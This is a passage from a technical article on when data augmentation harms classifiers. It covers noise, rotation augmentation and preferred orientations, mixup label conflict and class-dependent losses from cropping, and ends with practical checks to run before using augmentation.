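At σ = 0.5 this is 0.79, so a classifier that predicts class 1 whenever the output exceeds 0.5 still gets the middle point right. At σ = 1 the value is 0.45, and the classifier gets it wrong. The value falls to 0.5 at σ = 0.85, where the two outer points together weigh as much at 0 as the middle one. Since f is highest at 0, any noise above this level makes the classifier predict class 0 everywhere.

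The class's region shrinks before it disappears. It extends 0.50 to either side of 0 when σ = 0.5, 0.42 when σ = 0.7 and 0.27 when σ = 0.8. It shrinks because neighbouring training examples outnumber the class's own. With two training examples at 0, the value at 0 would be 1/(1 + exp(−1/(2σ²))), which is above 0.5 at every noise level. The classes most at risk are therefore small ones with other classes close by on several sides.

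Noise harms regression sooner than classification, as in the linear models of Lin and colleagues, because an output of 0.79 instead of 1 is already an error. Noise shaped to the data can avoid some collisions, as it did on the Swiss roll of Jacobsen and colleagues. Photographs are usually too far apart for collisions at ordinary noise levels, and there the noise usually reduces accuracy slightly on clean images and more in fog and low contrast.

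### A 6, a 9 and preferred orientations

If an upside-down 6 matched a 9 exactly, a classifier trained on all rotations could only guess between the two digits. With ten equally common digits, that would lower accuracy by 10 points. Real handwritten 6s and 9s differ slightly even after rotation, so the loss is smaller. When Lawrence and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, its accuracy was 98.8% without augmentation and 97.6% with random quarter turns.

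If 6 and 9 count as different shapes that happen to look alike, the correct label does not depend on rotation. Rotation destroys a regularity in the data, because people write digits one way up. Lawrence and colleagues call such a preference for certain orientations distributional symmetry breaking. It can carry information about the label, as it does for 6 and 9, or be an accident of convention, such as the way a program lines up crystals before saving them.

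Their test for preferred orientations needs no labels and no knowledge of how anyone collected the data:

1. Split the data set into two halves at random.
2. Rotate every example in one half by a random amount and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell the rotated half from the original half.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen.

An accuracy of 50% means that the network found no preferred orientation. With a finite group the accuracy cannot reach 100%, because some random rotations leave a picture in a position that also occurs in the original data. If the r versions of a picture have probabilities θ₁ to θᵣ in the original data, the best possible accuracy is

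1 − ½ × the sum of min(1/r, θᵢ).

With four possible rotations, the test's maximum accuracy is 87.5% if the shoes are always upright, and 72.5% if 70% are upright and 10% are in each of the other positions. On MNIST the measured accuracy was 86.9%, almost the maximum. For all rotations in three dimensions the maximum is 100%, and the test reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and 98.3% on QM9, a set of about 133,000 small molecules.

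The test also works for symmetries other than rotation. Some researchers train language models to generate crystals, using text that lists each crystal's atoms. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, yet shuffling it during training made the generated crystals worse. Lawrence and colleagues found that a classifier could tell shuffled lists from original ones 95% of the time, so the original lists follow a hidden convention.

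### Harm when the symmetry is true

Lawrence and colleagues study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and more examples than weights. They prove that if the true function is invariant, symmetry augmentation always lowers the expected error, even when some orientations are much more common in the inputs than others.

Averaging the outputs after ordinary training has no such guarantee. Take two features of variance 1 with a correlation of 0.9, a group that flips the sign of the second, and a true function that uses only the first. With 23 examples and label noise of variance 1, the expected error is 0.10 for ordinary regression, 0.05 for augmentation and 0.26 for averaging afterwards. Least squares estimates the sum of the two weights well but each weight poorly. The errors in the two weights nearly cancel in a prediction, but averaging removes the second weight, so the error in the first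 is no longer cancelled. As the correlation approaches 1, the error from averaging grows without limit. Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee that averaging never hurts does not apply here because it assumes symmetric data.

Symmetry augmentation can do harm even on perfectly symmetric data when the model has more weights than examples. Suppose there are 100 examples and 500 uncorrelated features, and the symmetry leaves 110 weights free. With true weights of length 1, label noise of variance 1 and no ridge penalty, the formulas give an error of about 1.05 without augmentation and about 10 with it. The augmented model has barely enough free weights to fit 100 noisy labels exactly, so some of those weights must be very large. A suitable ridge penalty would remove most of this increase in error.

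Lawrence and colleagues also prove that augmentation can do harm when the data have preferred orientations. They let a few strong directions in the data each combine an invariant feature with a non-invariant one. The non-invariant feature then helps predict the invariant one, but augmentation makes it unusable. Their simulation used 100 examples, 500 weights, 200 of them invariant, and 50 strong directions. With label noise of variance 0.25 and the strongest possible correlation, their formulas give an error of 0.31 without augmentation and 0.50 with it. Both methods are unbiased in this limit, so the gap is entirely variance. The ordinary model can spread the label noise over 450 weak directions, where it does little damage, while the augmented model has only 150. Augmentation also did worse in the simulations when the correlation was strong.

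### Aligned shapes and aligned molecules

Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks with and without random rotations and tested them on data in its original orientation:

| Data | Accuracy of the orientation test | No augmentation | Rotated training copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 86.9% | 98.8% correct | 97.6% correct |
| ModelNet40 objects | 93.9% | 78.1% correct | 62.0% correct |
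| QM7b dipole moments | 89.7% | error 100 | error 52 |
| QM9 dipole moments | 98.3% | error 275 | error 245 |

The QM7b errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit and the QM9 errors are in thousandths of a debye. All four data sets have strongly preferred orientations, but rotation augmentation lowered accuracy on the objects by 16 points and roughly halved the error for QM7b dipoles. Strongly preferred orientations are therefore not enough to predict that augmentation will do harm.

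The size of the accuracy loss on ModelNet40 depends on the network. Rotation augmentation lowered a different transformer's accuracy from 84.5% to 76.8%. On this dataset, rotation augmentation is harmful only if the objects will always be aligned in use. On randomly rotated test objects, the network from the table scored 16.9% without augmentation and 62.4% with it.

To explain the difference, Lawrence and colleagues test whether the orientation predicts the label. A small untrained network with built-in symmetry assigns an orientation to each input, and a second network predicts the label from that orientation alone. They repeat this after rotating every input at random, which removes any information in the orientation, and compare the two results. On ModelNet40 the accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio was 1.03 for dipole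 moments in QM7b and between 1.02 and 1.05 for three properties in QM9.

They tested the measure on a version of QM7b with every molecule rotated so that its dipole pointed along the same axis. The ratio rose to 3.54, and an ordinary network without augmentation beat one with built-in symmetry. They have not yet found a threshold above which augmentation is likely to hurt, and the measure worked poorly on MNIST. One possible reason is that four orientations can give only limited information about ten digits.

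The orientation test can also miss a harmful case that the label measure catches. In an artificial data set, two interleaved spirals lie at different heights, so a network can classify points by height. Randomly shifting points up or down removes that clue, so the network has to learn the spirals. Telling shifted points from original ones is just as hard as learning the spirals, so the orientation test stayed near 50% even though the augmentation was harmful.

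A weak link between orientation and label explains why rotation augmentation need not hurt on molecules, but not why it helps so much. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that it helps because small groups of atoms recur in many molecules, and a network gains from recognising them at any angle. When they cut the QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods, the score on the orientation test fell from 98.3% to 65.9%, which shows that the parts occur in far more varied orientations than the whole molecules. They describe their explanation as a hypothesis, and their own results show that it is incomplete. In ModelNet40, groups of 10 neighbouring points scored 55.6%, against 96.6% for whole objects, so the parts vary in orientation there too, yet rotation augmentation hurt.

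Lawrence and colleagues also used the trained orientation classifier to choose rotations, keeping only those that it rated at least 45% likely to come from the original data. They tested this on 1,000 MNIST images in three versions: all upright, all randomly rotated, and only the digits 3, 4 and 5 rotated. In each case, this selective augmentation did nearly as well as the better of full augmentation and no augmentation.

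### Label conflict in mixup

Mixup can blend two images into one that looks like a real example of a class neither belongs to. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, give the example of a handwritten 1 and 5 that blend into something like an 8. The blend is labelled half "1" and half "5", while real 8s in the training set are labelled "8". They call this manifold intrusion, and prove that no function can fit both the real examples and the blends when it happens. Mixup is meant to reduce over-fitting, but in this case it causes under-fitting.

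The three points on the line show the effect without any noise. Suppose every pair is mixed equally often, with λ uniform between 0 and 1. Blends of the points at −1 and 1 all have label 0, but some land near 0, where the label should be 1. The best output between the training points is then two-thirds of 1 − |x|, and class 1 reaches only 0.25 to either side of 0. Without the blends of −1 and 1, the output would be 1 − |x| and class 1 would reach 0.5 to either side.

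Guo and colleagues compared test errors on eight image data sets, using mixup with its default setting. Their own method, AdaMixUp, trains an extra network to tell blends from real images and learns mixing weights that keep the two apart:

| Data set | No mixup | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.37% | 6.92% | 6.21% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.50% | 3.80% | 3.12% |
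| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 21.0% |
| A fifth of CIFAR-10 | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% |
| A fifth of CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, small images | 53.0% | 54.9% | 49.2% |

Mixup raised the error on four of the eight datasets, but label conflict may not be the cause. Mixup helped on the full CIFAR sets and hurt on a fifth of the same images, and having fewer images does not make blends more likely to resemble a third class. On MNIST, AdaMixUp learned mixing weights that averaged about one half, the same ratio as in the example of the false 8, so few pairs of digits can collide. There is better evidence for label conflict on CIFAR-100, where removing the part of AdaMixUp that detects collisions raised its error from 21.0% to 24.8%.

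*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023), however, suggests that blends almost always fall in the gaps between classes, because real images fill so little of the space. It measures the distance from each blend to the nearest real example of any third class, in the feature space of a network trained on CIFAR-100. The average was 0.46 for ordinary mixup and between 0.45 and 0.47 for four more elaborate methods. Some blends could still fall much closer to a third class than the average, and 0.46 is hard to judge without the distances between real examples.

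The evidence of conflict is stronger for text, where mixup blends the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model. *inversedMixup* (2026) turns the blends back into readable sentences and has people label them. Conflicts were widespread at every mixing ratio, but they include sentences that belong entirely to one of the original two classes, where only the split label is wrong, as well as sentences that belong to a third class. Having a language model give each sentence a single label reduced the conflicts and improved results.

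Other remedies change either the labels of the blends or which examples are mixed. *GenLabel* (2022) relabels each blend using generative models, which estimate how likely each class is to produce it. On nine clusters of points in the plane, where blends of two clusters often land on a third, the new labels matched those of an ideal classifier. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) favours mixing examples that are close together. On the three-point line, this would drop the blends of −1 and 1 and restore the middle class's full region.

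### Classes that lose while the average gains

Average accuracy can hide harm to particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random crops, lowering the minimum share of the image a crop could keep from 100% to 8% and repeating each setting 20 times. Average accuracy rose as this minimum fell, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over when they reused the network to recognise species in another collection, where the crops in the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

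Weight decay, like augmentation, helped some classes and hurt others. In a statistical test at the 99% level, crops failed to improve 2.6% of the classes for ResNet-50, and weight decay failed to improve 15.3%. For ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer network, the shares were 0% and 63.9%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (Jiang, Ban and Weng, 2024) also concludes that the effect is general. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to mixup and related methods.

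Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that lost accuracy, but those classes lost just as much as before. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, trace the loss to crops of other classes. A tight crop of a car can show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify pictures of wheels as "car". Leaving the "wheel" images uncropped doesn't prevent this.

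They also found that much of the reported harm comes from the labels. Many ImageNet pictures have more than one reasonable label, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", mean practically the same thing. When they accepted any reasonable label as correct, the average loss on the 50 worst-hit classes fell from 5 points to 1. With these labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest under the strongest crops. Real harm remained for some classes. About 53% of the confusions they examined were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

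Their remedy follows from the car and wheel example. They found the classes that the network wrongly assigned to images more often under strong crops, and weakened the crops for the 50 worst of these. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while the average over all classes slipped from 76.8% to 76.7%. Removing crops from the harmed classes themselves had given 43.0% on those classes. Milder crops for every class gave 59.1% on the harmed classes but lowered the average to 74.7%. The targeted remedy therefore recovers a little under half of the harmed classes' loss with almost no drop in the average.

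Jiang and colleagues keep the augmentation fixed and change each class's weight in the loss during training. After every round, they multiply each weight by exp(−τ × the class's accuracy), where τ sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. At τ = 1, two equally weighted classes with accuracies of 90% and 50% would get new weights of 0.40 and 0.60. Putting all the weight on the worst class made training oscillate, so they keep every weight above a minimum. On six data sets, this made accuracy more even across classes with limited effect on the average. *Class-specific Data Augmentation for Plant Stress Classification* (2024) instead uses a genetic algorithm to search for the best augmentations for each class. Mean accuracy per class rose from 95.1% to 97.6%, but the baseline used no augmentation, so the gain may not come from treating the classes differently.

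### Checks before use

Most of these harms are cheaper to look for than to repair.

- *Noise.* For each example, find the distance d to the nearest example with a different label. The share of noisy copies that cross the midpoint between the two is Φ(−d/2σ). In the three-point example, 16% of the middle point's copies cross on each side at σ = 0.5, and 28% at σ = 0.85, where the class vanishes. Images will usually pass this check, so test the trained network on clean, foggy and low-contrast images as well.
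- *Rotations and other groups.* Ask first whether inputs will arrive in every orientation. If they will, augment even if accuracy on aligned test data falls. If not, run the orientation test, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics card for ModelNet40. If it finds a preference, measure whether the orientation predicts the label, which took about 8.5 hours. A clear link is a reason to augment less or not at all. Also look for pairs of classes that the group turns into each other, such as 6 and 9.
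- *Erasing and cropping.* Run a network that is already trained on altered copies and record its accuracy class by class. Balestriero and colleagues did this with six networks. On average the label stayed recognisable until a crop kept less than about 30% of the image, but 8% was enough for some classes, and others began to suffer at around 50%. Cutout and changes of colour gave the same pattern.
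- *Mixup.* Look at a sample of blends, and measure how far each one lies from the nearest real example of a third class, compared with the usual distance between real examples of different classes. Try several values of α, including no mixup, especially when data are scarce.

For any strong augmentation, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with a milder version and comparing the two class by class. The comparison should count each class's false positives as well as its false negatives, because the false positives show which class's augmentation to weaken.
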